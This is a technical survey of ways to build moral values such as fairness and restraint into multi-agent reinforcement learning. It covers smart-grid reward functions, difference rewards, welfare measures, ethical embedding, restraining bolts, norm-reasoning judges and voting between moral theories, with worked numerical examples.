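The reward functions in Chaput and colleagues' experiments cover the four values unevenly. A comfort reward stands for security of supply, and an equity reward for inclusiveness. An over-consumption reward covers part of sustainability. It counts the energy agents take beyond the local supply, which the grid then buys automatically, but not the energy they deliberately buy for their batteries. No reward function covers affordability. Scheirlinck and colleagues describe the simulator as a common test bed for comparing methods and warn that agents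 trained in it could not run a real grid.

### Rewarding each agent for its contribution

If every agent's reward is G, the score the designer has chosen for the whole group, the reward does not distinguish useful agents from wasteful ones. Rewarding each agent only for its own results does distinguish them, but it encourages greed. In an example from Chaput and colleagues, robots that are each rewarded for the waste they bring to a bin may learn to steal waste from one another.

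A difference reward is a compromise between the two. It compares the group's actual score with the score the group would have had without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z stands for the situation and everyone's actions, and z₋ᵢ for the same situation if agent i had not acted. A positive result means agent i's action improved the group's score. The effects of the other agents' actions appear in both terms and largely cancel out, so the reward depends mostly on what agent i did.

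G(z₋ᵢ) is hard to obtain because nobody observes how the hour would have gone if agent i had done nothing. A designer can simulate that hour, which takes extra computation for every agent at every step, or use a shortcut.

### The equity reward

The equity reward in the simulator uses a shortcut. The group score is 1 minus the Hoover index of the buildings' comforts, so 1 means perfect equality. For the hypothetical score, ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.differentiated.equity* deletes the agent's comfort from the list and computes the index for the rest, which matches the published formula:

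R = [1 − Hoover(all comforts)] − [1 − Hoover(the others' comforts)]

Take again the three households with comforts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The group's equality is 0.83. Each household's reward is this figure minus the equality of the other two:

| Household | Its comfort | Equality of the other two | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Richest** | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.08 |
| **Poorest** | 0.3 | 0.90 | −0.07 |

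The worst-off household gets a penalty but the best-off one doesn't, because the formula measures how well a household fits in with the rest. Removing the worst-off household leaves comforts of 0.9 and 0.6, which are fairly close together, so adding 0.3 makes the group less equal. Removing the best-off household leaves 0.6 and 0.3, which are as unequal, in proportion to their total, as all three together.

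The penalty makes more sense as a guide to future actions than as a judgment of past ones. If the poorest household raises its comfort to 0.4, its reward improves from −0.07 to −0.04. The reward peaks at +0.03 when its comfort reaches 0.75, the average of the other two, and declines after that. In a group of any size, if the others' comforts stay fixed, an agent gets its highest equity reward by matching their average. The poorest household therefore learns to take more energy. It usually can, because the grid automatically buys whatever the local plant cannot supply. If the grid could run out, the household would keep receiving a penalty for a shortage it could not end.

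The richest household also has a reason to move toward the average. Its reward would be highest, at +0.06, with a comfort of 0.45, even if no other household gained from what it gave up.

The shortcut causes a more serious problem when one household helps another. Suppose the richest household gives away stored energy, which raises the poorest household's comfort from 0.3 to 0.5 while its own stays at 0.9. The group's equality rises from 0.83 to 0.88. The shortcut compares this with the equality of the other two households, whose comforts still include the effect of the gift. At 0.6 and 0.5, their equality is 0.95, so the helper's reward falls from 0 to 0.88 − 0.95 = −0.07. A true difference reward would compare the result with an hour in which the helper had given nothing. The others would then have had comforts of 0.6 and 0.3, and the helper's reward would be 0.88 − 0.83 = +0.05.

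The simulator package also contains a plain version of the reward, in ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.per_agent.equity*, which sets each agent's reward to the whole group's equality. Under that version, the helper's reward would rise from 0.83 to 0.88, as a designer would want, but the rewards of the two households that did nothing would rise by the same amount.

### The over-consumption reward

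The second group measure deals with restraint. Call the energy that all agents take from the local supply T, whether they consume or store it, and the part of T that exceeds the supply OC. A natural group score is 1 − OC/T, the share of the energy taken that the neighbourhood could actually provide. For an agent that takes x, a standard difference reward would be

D = [1 − OC/T] − [1 − OC₋ᵢ/(T − x)]

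where OC₋ᵢ is the excess that would remain without the agent. The formula that Chaput and colleagues print is different:

R = 1 − OC/T − (OC − x)/(T − x)

The 1 from the second bracket is missing and the last term has the opposite sign. A printing error seems unlikely, because Chaput gives the formula with the same signs. The program in ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.differentiated.over_consumption* also uses these signs, but it divides the last term by T instead of T − x. It is uncertain which version produced the published results, because the experiments ran on an earlier, closed version of the simulator. Scheirlinck and colleagues describe the public code as a port that stays as close as possible to that earlier version.

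Working through an example shows how much the signs matter. Suppose the local plant supplies 100 units and nobody gives any energy back. The table compares the three formulas for a household whose neighbours take either 90 units or 250:

| Neighbours take | Household takes | Standard difference reward | Printed formula | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
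| 90 | 20 | −0.09 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 250 | 10 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| 250 | 50 | −0.07 | −0.27 | −0.17 |

The printed formula gives better incentives than a reader would expect from its signs. While there is energy to spare, it encourages the household to take what is left, and once the supply runs out, it penalises every further unit. The last term does no harm during a shortage because OC − x equals the neighbours' take minus the supply, which the household cannot affect.

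The printed formula loses the main advantage of a difference reward. Under the standard formula, a household that takes nothing gets the same reward whatever its neighbours do, as it should. The printed formula lowers that household's reward from 1.00 to −0.20 when the neighbours become greedy, because the reversed sign makes their behaviour count twice instead of cancelling out. The household then has to learn the small effect of its own action despite much larger swings in reward that it did not cause.

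Another flaw in the public code is that the household earns more by taking more when the neighbours take more than twice the supply, as the last three rows show. A larger take increases T, which brings a negative reward closer to zero. Agents that had learned reasonably well would seldom meet this case. The best algorithm's lowest average score on this reward in any setting was 0.80, which corresponds to a group that takes about 1.25 times the supply. The flaw could matter early in training or with a worse algorithm.

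### Combining group and private values

Agents rewarded only for avoiding over-consumption could succeed by consuming nothing, so Chaput and colleagues combine this reward with one for comfort, either as a weighted sum (0.8 for over-consumption and 0.2 for comfort) or as a product. They also test two rewards that change during the run, to imitate a society whose priorities change. The first uses only over-consumption until hour 2,000, then the average of over-consumption and equity. The second is the same until hour 6,000, when it switches to the equally weighted average of over-consumption, equity and comfort.

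Equal weights do not give the values equal influence, because an agent's effect on a group measure shrinks as the group grows. Suppose all 26 buildings have a comfort of 0.5 and one household raises its own to 1. Its comfort reward increases by 0.5, while its equity reward drops by only about 0.04. Its effect on over-consumption is even smaller, because a household accounts for less than 1% of total consumption if every building draws the same fraction of its maximum. So when comfort is included in the average, a household has almost every reason to put its own comfort first. The school, with more than 60% of the total, has a much stronger reason to limit its consumption. This division of responsibility may be sensible, but it results from the sizes of the buildings rather than from a decision about who should make sacrifices.

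A designer could correct this by multiplying each group reward by the number of agents, although the multiplication would also magnify any noise.

### Training results

Each observation in these experiments consists of 11 continuous numbers and each action of six, which allows far too many combinations for a Q-learning table. Chaput and colleagues solve this with self-organizing maps, which are small grids of reference points that move toward incoming data. Their algorithm, QSOM, gives each agent a map of 144 typical situations and another of nine typical actions. It matches an observation to the nearest typical situation, picks one of the nine actions, usually one with a high estimated value, and adds a little random noise to it. If the altered action turns out better than expected, the action map moves toward it.

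Most learning algorithms explore less and change their estimates more slowly as training goes on. QSOM keeps its exploration and learning rates constant so that agents can still respond when the reward changes. QDSOM is a variant whose maps reorganize more readily when the data shift. The main comparison is with DDPG, a widely used method that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them.

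Each algorithm ran ten times in each setting. The score is the average of the group's measure over all the hours of a run, so an over-consumption score of 0.87 means that roughly 13% of the energy taken exceeded the local supply. The table gives the scores for needs that vary through the year, with the 26-building group first and the 100-building group second:

| Reward | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
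| **Equity** | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| **Over-consumption** | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.78 |
| **Weighted sum with comfort** | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| **Product with comfort** | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| **Changes once** | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| **Changes twice** | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.71 |

QSOM did best overall, and its scores fell only slightly in the larger group. Restraint was clearly harder to learn than equality. QDSOM never beat QSOM, even when the rewards changed and its more flexible maps should have helped.

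An equity score of 1.00 shows that the buildings had almost the same comfort, averaged over the run. This result is meaningful because another algorithm, MADDPG, scored only 0.53 to 0.56 on the same task. But the average includes the first hours, when the agents had learned nothing, so the buildings must have reached equal comfort very quickly. Equality is probably easy to achieve when the grid always supplies the energy that each building requests.

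The score also leaves out information most people would want before calling the neighbourhood fair. Like any equality index, it ignores how comfortable the buildings are overall. It is also insensitive to individuals in a large group. If one building out of 100 had no comfort for the entire run and the others were equally comfortable, the score would be 0.99. Finally, it treats each hour separately. Chaput points out that people might accept a building consuming more than average if it had consumed less before, but this reward ignores past consumption.

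The changing rewards are the most direct test of whether agents can take on new values. QSOM's lead over DDPG in the table's 26-building setting is poor evidence that it adapts better, because DDPG was already far behind on over-consumption alone. The other three settings, two of which use a simpler daily pattern of needs, are more informative because the two algorithms did about equally well on over-consumption. In those settings, QSOM scored 0.82 to 0.90 on the reward that changes once, and DDPG scored 0.74 to 0.81. DDPG was only 0.04 or 0.05 behind on the weighted sum, which combines values without changing midway. The change itself therefore seems to have lowered DDPG's scores. A run with over-consumption and equity combined from the start would have shown whether it did.

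Even QSOM faced a trade-off when equity was added. With 26 buildings and yearly needs, it scored 0.87 both on over-consumption alone and on the reward that later adds equity. If over-consumption stayed at 0.87 after the change, equality must also have averaged about 0.87, far below the 1.00 that the agents reached when equality was their only goal. The two values conflict here because the equity reward encourages a building with low comfort to take more energy.

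The reward that changes twice is the least demanding of the combinations. Suppose every building took all the energy its occupants wanted, and half of that energy exceeded the local supply. Comfort and equality would both be close to 1, and the average of the three measures would still be about 0.83.

Both rewards keep the old value when they add new ones. The public version of the simulator includes a harder test, described in ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.differentiated.adaptability*, in which agents pursue equity for 3,000 hours and then have to switch entirely to comfort and over-consumption. The published scores do not cover that test.

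### Rewarding fairness and efficiency together

To make the overall level count, Jiang and Lu include the total in the same reward as the agent's distance from an equal share. Their method, FEN (Fair-Efficient Network), starts from each agent's utility u, which is its average reward over all the time that has passed. The agent then learns to maximize

r = (ū/c) / (ε + |u/ū − 1|)

where ū is the average utility of all the agents, c is the most that an agent can earn in one step, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The numerator rises when the group makes better use of its resources. The denominator grows as the agent moves away from the average in either direction. Because u covers the whole history, agents that take turns count as equal, and one that went short earlier can catch up later. This deals with Chaput's objection about past consumption.

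For the three households, with c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the richest and the poorest each get a reward of 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1, while the middle one gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. If all three comforts were a tenth as large, the rewards would be too.

Unlike the equity reward, FEN treats the richest and the poorest household alike. But both rewards can encourage a well-off agent to give something up without benefiting anyone. If the richest household cut its comfort to 0.45, the group's average would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, but the household's FEN reward would rise from 1 to 4.5 because it would now be exactly average.

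Jiang and Lu answer this for problems in which agents compete for a limited resource and one can use whatever another gives up. They prove that if all agents maximize this reward perfectly over an endless future, the result is Pareto efficient, meaning no agent could do better without another doing worse. They also prove that the agents get equal shares when the resource is fully used. The proofs describe ideal policies, and agents that learn from limited experience may fall short of them. The reward also relies on the approximation that a single agent hardly affects the group's average, which is less accurate in small groups.

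This reward may be hard for a single policy to learn, because the right action in a given situation depends on how well the agent has done so far. Each agent therefore has a controller that selects one of several sub-policies every few steps. One sub-policy pursues only the task's reward, and the others learn different behaviours that the controller can use when the agent has more than its share. The agents compute ū without a central coordinator. Each keeps its own estimate and repeatedly moves it toward the estimates of the agents it can see, until they roughly agree.

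In one test, four agents on a five-by-five grid shared a single resource that only one could occupy at a time. An agent earned 1 for each step it spent there. Selfish agents used the resource the most, but one of them got almost all of the reward, averaging 0.88 per step, and the worst-off agent got nothing. Among the methods compared, FEN had the smallest differences between agents and the highest reward for the worst-off agent. FEN agents used the resource slightly less in total than the selfish agents did. Some loss is unavoidable when agents take turns, because the resource is empty while one agent leaves and another moves in.

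### Giving more weight to the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. The simplest group score based on this idea is the utility of the worst-off agent. Jiang and Lu's comparison included agents that maximized this score, agents that maximized the group's average utility, and agents that maximized a combination of the two.

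They found that separate learners had difficulty maximizing the lowest utility. With any shared score, an agent has trouble telling which of its own actions were good, and using the lowest utility makes this worse. Most of the time, a middle-ranking agent's actions don't affect the worst-off agent's utility, so the score gives it no information about those actions. Agents that maximized the average utility had a similar problem. They used less of the resource than the selfish agents did but still shared it very unequally.

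Economists have a family of measures that lies between the average and the minimum, the generalised Gini welfare functions. The designer sorts the agents from worst-off to best-off and computes

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and the weights get smaller along the list. Equal weights would give the average, and a weight of 1 for the worst-off agent with 0 for everyone else gives the minimum. For three households, weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 produce exactly the average comfort multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If all the weights are positive, any household's gain raises W, and a gain for the poorest raises it most.

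A designer can also start from the average and subtract a penalty for inequality:

W = average comfort − λ × Hoover index

The number λ sets how much average comfort the designer would give up for more equality. The table applies these scores to four possible outcomes for the three households, with λ = 1 in the last column:

| Comforts | Average | 1 − Hoover | Lowest comfort | Gini welfare | Average minus penalty |
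|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 (original) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 (middle helps poorest) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 (richest loses, nobody gains) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (equal, but less in total) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the middle household helps the poorest, only the lowest comfort and the Gini welfare function improve. This transfer does not change the Hoover index. The third outcome is levelling down. It improves the equality index, leaves the lowest comfort unchanged, and worsens the last two scores.

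With the penalty, the equal outcome scores higher than the original when λ is above 0.6, even though the households lose a sixth of their average comfort. When λ is above 3, the score can also rise through levelling down, where one household loses comfort and nobody gains. The Gini welfare function never rises in that case, as long as its weights are positive.

All of these scores describe the group, so the designer must decide how to divide them among the agents. Giving every agent the same W brings back the problem of credit. Rewarding each household by the difference between the scores with and without it, as the simulator does for equity, would again penalise the poorest. Without the household at 0.3, the lowest comfort would be 0.6, so that household's reward under the Rawlsian score would be 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Comparing the score with what it would have been if the household had done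 nothing that hour would avoid this, provided the designer can simulate that case.

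## The value as a rule or priority that the task may not override

When fairness is one term in a sum, a large enough gain in another term can outweigh it. Suppose a household agent's reward is its comfort plus 0.5 times the neighbourhood's equality. An action that lowers equality by 0.2 reduces the reward by 0.1, so the agent will take it if comfort rises by more than 0.1. If the designer later doubles the comfort reward to speed up training, that threshold falls to 0.05, even though nobody decided that fairness matters less.

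For some values, people reject any trade-off against the task. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a robot that has to buy something and should never steal it. They want an agent to satisfy the moral value first and pursue its task only in ways compatible with that value.

### The smallest weight that puts the value first

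Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each objective, so every policy has several expected totals instead of one. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Usually several policies are undominated, so the designer needs a way to choose among them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the task only to break ties, calling a policy ethical-optimal if it gets the most task reward among the policies with the best possible ethical score.

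Common learning algorithms such as Q-learning need a single reward, so the researchers combine the two objectives into a sum, task reward + w × ethical reward. To avoid trading ethical reward for task reward, they calculate how large w must be for every policy that maximizes the sum to be ethical-optimal. They call this step ethical embedding.

Suppose policy A earns 10 on the task and 0 on the value, while policy B earns 6 and 10. The sum favours B when 6 + 10w > 10, so w must exceed 0.4. For any less ethical policy that earns more on the task, the condition is

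w > (extra task reward) / (missing ethical reward)

The policies that almost satisfy the value are often the hardest to rule out. If a policy C earned 9 on the task and 9 on the value, B would score higher overall only if the weight on the value were above (9 − 6)/(10 − 9) = 3. The required weight also depends on the task reward. If A earned 50 on the task instead of 10, ruling it out would take a weight above 4.4, so a designer who changes the task reward has to recalculate the weight.

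Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small game about civility. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent gets 20 for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. Three policies are the best choice at some weight:

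| Policy | Expected task reward | Expected ethical reward | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Throws the rubbish aside regardless** | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| **Avoids hitting the other agent** | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| **Takes the rubbish to the bin** | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The algorithm only has to compare the two most ethical policies in this list, which gives a threshold weight of (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7. A designer who guessed a weight of 6 would have produced an agent that obeys the prohibition but doesn't always use the bin. With a weight just above 7, a Q-learning agent settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

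The ethical reward has two parts, a penalty for breaking a norm and a positive reward for a praiseworthy act, because moral philosophers distinguish duties from acts that are good but optional, such as charity. But an ethical-optimal agent has to collect as much of the positive reward as it can before its task counts at all, so the optional acts become compulsory. An agent rewarded for every apple it gave away would keep giving as long as doing so raised its ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem too restrictive but defend it as necessary for the guarantee.

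A sufficient weight provably exists if the environment is finite and at least one policy both obeys every norm and earns the most praise possible. The method covers a single moral value, whose norms must not contradict one another. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the guarantee applies once the learned policy is close enough to the optimal one.

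The theorem covers one learner, and the other agent in the civility game follows a fixed routine. Vishwanath and colleagues cite an extension from the same group, *Building multi-agent environments with theoretical guarantees on the learning of ethical policies*. Extending the theorem to several learners is difficult because each agent's best policy then depends on what the others learn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the designer can add w times the two-player equality measure to each payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + w and defecting gives 4 + 0.4w, so cooperation is better once w exceeds about 1.67. Against a defector, cooperating gives 1 + 0.4w and defecting gives 2 + w, so defection is better at every weight. Mutual defection therefore stays stable however large w is, as it does with the equality reward alone.

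### Restraining bolts

The rewards in the civility game depend on a single action in a single situation, but many rules concern a sequence of events, such as "after the low-stock alarm, pick nothing until the stock has recovered". *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to teach an agent such rules. The name comes from a Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do.

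The restraining bolt is a separate module with its own sensors. The designer writes each rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A program converts the rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events happen. For the alarm rule, the states could be "no alarm", "alarm in force" and "rule broken". The bolt gives the agent an extra reward when the sequence of events satisfies the rule. It also adds the automaton's current state to the agent's observation, because otherwise the orchard could look the same to the agent before and after the alarm.

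De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't need the bolt's other information. In one example, a robot at a party must serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot can't recognize people, judge their age or remember who has had what, but the bolt tracks all this. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to satisfy the rule after about a minute. The guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which drinks to take to which seat. If an adult and a child swapped seats after training, it would presumably take the alcohol to the child.

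The restraining bolt only rewards the agent for following the rules. It doesn't block any actions, despite its name, and the designer still has to choose a large enough reward. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will obey during training, or even afterwards, since a designer can write a rule that no agent could satisfy.

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance, because many norms apply only in certain circumstances. An agent that must stop picking when the alarm sounds complies trivially whenever there is no alarm. If it were rewarded for this, it could collect more reward by prolonging the episode. Penalties also suit contrary-to-duty obligations, which specify what an agent must do after it has broken another norm. For example, a household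 that takes more than its share of energy might have to return some the next day.

These bolts still relied on trial and error to set the penalties. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), by the same three researchers, lets the designer rank the norms and then calculates the penalties with an extended version of ethical embedding. Each norm becomes a separate objective. The agent first finds the policies that minimize violations of the top norm, then picks from these the ones that least violate the second norm, and so on, with the task last.

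In one test, a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The first norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to avoid dangerous areas. The norms conflict because every route to the market passes through one dangerous area. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed that area but avoided another that would have led to more resources.

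The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the norm against entering dangerous areas ranked lower. This is probably because selling goods already gives the merchant a reason to reach the market, while the extra resources give it a reason to enter the second dangerous area. A designer who gave the more important norm the larger penalty could easily have got the wrong behaviour.

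Learning a separate estimate for each norm also lets the designer suspend a norm without retraining the agent. In another test, the merchant obeyed a ban on cutting wood, cut some when a temporary exception took effect, and then obeyed the ban again. However, calculating the penalties for the two conflicting norms took about two and a half hours on a computer with up to 256 GB of memory, even though the environment was only modest in size.

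The guarantee covers the expected discounted number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 50 steps from now adds only about 0.005 to the total, so postponing a violation can score almost as well as avoiding it.

### When strict priority is too strict

In many environments, every useful action carries some risk of breaking a norm. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose highest-priority norm is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always adds some risk of one, so the car stays parked. Ethical embedding would give the same result. If a trip is worth 10 and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, which loses one ethical point, the method would set the ethical weight above 10 million and keep the car in the garage. Similarly, a household with an absolute ban on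 over-consumption would draw nothing from the local plant whenever it was unsure how much its neighbours would take.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore loosen the ranking. They train agents with many different penalties and choose the penalties that score best on a measure that multiplies a norm's importance by a number b for each step up the ranking. With b = 10, one percentage point of compliance with a norm counts as much as ten points with the norm ranked just below it. Gains on a lower-ranked norm can again outweigh losses on a higher one, but the designer sets the trade-off openly.

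They tested this in Pac-Man, where the agent collects food in a maze and can sometimes earn 200 points by eating a ghost. Without norms, agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With a norm against eating ghosts, they ate fewer than 0.01, and their average score fell from about 1,500 to between 840 and 870. They then added a conflicting norm of higher priority, which required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. Agents trained with PPO broke this norm in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts, close to the required one. Agents trained with deep Q-networks broke it in 41% of games and won only 18%. The penalties had been tuned for PPO, which may explain part of the gap, but the result shows how much compliance can depend on the learning algorithm.

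In a variant where the agent could eat one of the two ghosts freely, raising b improved compliance with the higher norm slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse.

Constrained learning is another way to keep the car from staying in the garage just to avoid collisions. The designer sets a limit, such as one collision per million trips, and the agent maximizes its task reward within that limit. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constraints cannot express an order of priority between objectives. A constraint also does not reward the agent for doing better than the limit, so households allowed 5% over-consumption may well use all of it.

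### Judges that reason about the rules

A designer can also base the agent's reward on the conclusions of a program that reasons about norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. The prover takes the rules and the facts of the situation and works out which obligations apply. Deontic logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" means that a rule holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) treats a norm as defeated when another norm creates an exception to it and the conditions for that exception hold. For example, a ban on drawing extra energy could have an exception for a household that runs medical equipment.

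Chaput uses this idea in the smart grid, with a separate judge for each moral value. In one version, the judges apply logical rules to an agent's situation and action. In the other, AJAR, they use argument graphs. The designer writes arguments for and against the claim that an action was moral, specifies when each applies, and marks which arguments defeat which others. The judge discards the defeated arguments and turns the rest into a reward. AJAR is also available as a software library.

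Suppose a judge for inclusiveness has three arguments. "The household shared stored energy" counts in favour, "the household took more than the average" counts against, and "the household was far less comfortable than the others" defeats the second argument. A simple reward is the share of the remaining arguments that count in favour. A comfortable household that shares energy but takes more than average gets 0.5. A household that does the same but is far less comfortable than the others gets 1. Residents can read and dispute these arguments more easily than a Hoover index. But a few arguments produce only a few possible rewards. Unless the designer adds more arguments, a household that takes slightly more than average gets the same judgment as one that takes ten times as much, so an agent may get no credit for gradual improvement.

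If the agent adds up the judges' rewards, it can't tell which value scored poorly. Scores of 1.0 for comfort and 0.2 for inclusiveness have the same total as 0.6 for each. In the last part of the thesis, Chaput's agents learn a separate estimate for each value, and users set a minimum for each. When no action meets every minimum, the agent treats the situation as a dilemma and asks its user to choose. It then applies that choice to similar situations, within limits the user sets. This gives the people affected a say in how to resolve conflicts, but it depends on their choosing sensible minimums. The agent will rarely ask if the minimums are too low, and it will ask constantly if they are too high, especially in a simulation where energy is usually scarce.

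### Voting between moral theories

A designer may also be unsure which moral theory to encode. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and treat the theories as voters whose influence depends on their credence and not on the size of their scores. If the scores were instead multiplied by credence and added up, the result would depend on the units each theory uses. A utilitarian theory might count the people harmed, while a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, could score a broken rule as −1 or −100, and it's unclear how to compare either number with a count of people.

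They tested this on versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or push a large man in its way. The table shows the scores when ten people are on the main track. In variance voting, the method that Ecoffet and Lehman adapt from moral philosophy, each theory's vote is its score minus its average score, divided by the standard deviation of its scores. The votes below assume that the agent only ever faces this one choice:

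| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push the man** | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| **Switch tracks** | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| **Do nothing** | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

With equal credences, the agent switches tracks, which is neither theory's first choice but is acceptable to both. Multiplying the deontological scores by 100 would not change the votes. If the agent added up the raw scores instead, the same change would make it choose to do nothing. Across many situations, the method uses the average variance, so a theory's vote is stronger in situations where its scores for the options differ more.

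Ecoffet and Lehman also tried Nash voting, in which each theory has an equal budget of votes and learns to use it strategically. The theory with the higher credence got its first choice even when its lead was tiny, and the agent almost never chose the compromise. In the classic trolley problem, the number of people in danger also made no difference. It did matter when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, because votes saved in the first could then be used in the second.

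Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that irrelevant options can change its decisions. Adding a "doomsday" option that would harm many people made the agent more likely to do nothing, although neither theory would ever choose it. The new option greatly increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, which weakened the utilitarian vote on the other options. Arrow's theorem shows that any deterministic voting system must sometimes respond to irrelevant options or override a unanimous preference, unless a single voter decides everything.

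Voting among moral theories also allows a prohibition to be overridden. If the theory behind the prohibition has a credence of 30%, the other theories can outvote it, even if it forbids the act absolutely.

### Who writes the rules, and what the guarantee covers

With each of these methods, someone has to decide what counts as moral. In the civility game, the researchers made it permissible to throw rubbish on the ground as long as it hits nobody, and many people would have chosen a stricter norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan point out that even when an algorithm finds the right weight, a person can still write the ethical reward incorrectly. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) instead learn the rewards from several people's demonstrations and combine them in tasks where the norms conflict. This gives more people a say, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that copying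 people teaches an agent human habits, which are not necessarily ethical.

The guarantees also apply only to the reward the designer has written, and giving that reward strict priority can magnify its faults. Suppose three households can reach only two outcomes, one with comforts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the other with all three at 0.1. Equality, measured by the Hoover index, is 0.97 in the first outcome and a perfect 1 in the second. If equality is the ethical objective and average comfort is the task, ethical embedding would give equality a weight of about 30 and guarantee that the optimal policy leaves everyone at 0.1. The first outcome would score higher under an equally weighted sum of average comfort and equality, by 1.84 to 1.10.

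## The value as a habit or as something learned from other agents

Because an agent can follow its formula perfectly and still leave every household at 0.1, some researchers conclude that designers should stop trying to write moral values down in full. People rarely learn to share from a definition of fairness. They learn by practising and seeing how others react, and most eventually share even when nobody is watching. Perhaps agents could acquire values in a similar way.

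*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* argues against both rules and rewards. Rules require the designer to state the principles in advance, so they tend to fail in ambiguous situations or when conditions change. An agent can also obey a rule without acquiring a lasting habit. A reward that adds several values together hides the trade-offs between them, and an agent may find ways to raise the total without serving any of them.

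The paper instead draws on virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character rather than from rules or outcomes. A virtue such as honesty is a stable disposition that people develop through practice. In a learning agent, a virtue would be a property of the policy, tested by whether the agent's behavior stays the same when its partners or incentives change.

The paper recommends four lines of work. Agents would learn by watching others that behave reasonably well, though not perfectly, and would have a separate reward for each value. A penalty during training would keep their policies close to a chosen disposition. Designers would also draw on a wider range of ethical traditions, such as the Daoist idea of *wu wei*, which might become a preference for low-impact, reversible actions. The paper also sketches an architecture in which a filter first blocks any action that breaks a non-negotiable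 rule. Another component then chooses between a policy trained for virtue and one trained to produce the best overall outcome.

The filter brings back fixed rules, but only where flexibility would be dangerous. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open whether methods like these can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single reward.

### Pulling a policy toward a disposition

Affinity-based reinforcement learning puts the value in neither the reward nor the observation. The designer specifies a prior, π₀, which sets how often an agent of the desired character would take each action. Training then penalizes the policy for departing from it. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, give the example of a delivery van that prefers right turns because they are safer. The van still reaches its destination, but not by the shortest route.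 The agent maximizes

J = E[R] − λL, where L = (1/M) Σ [π(aⱼ) − π₀(aⱼ)]²

Here R is the task reward, M is the number of actions, π(aⱼ) is how often the agent takes action j on average, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

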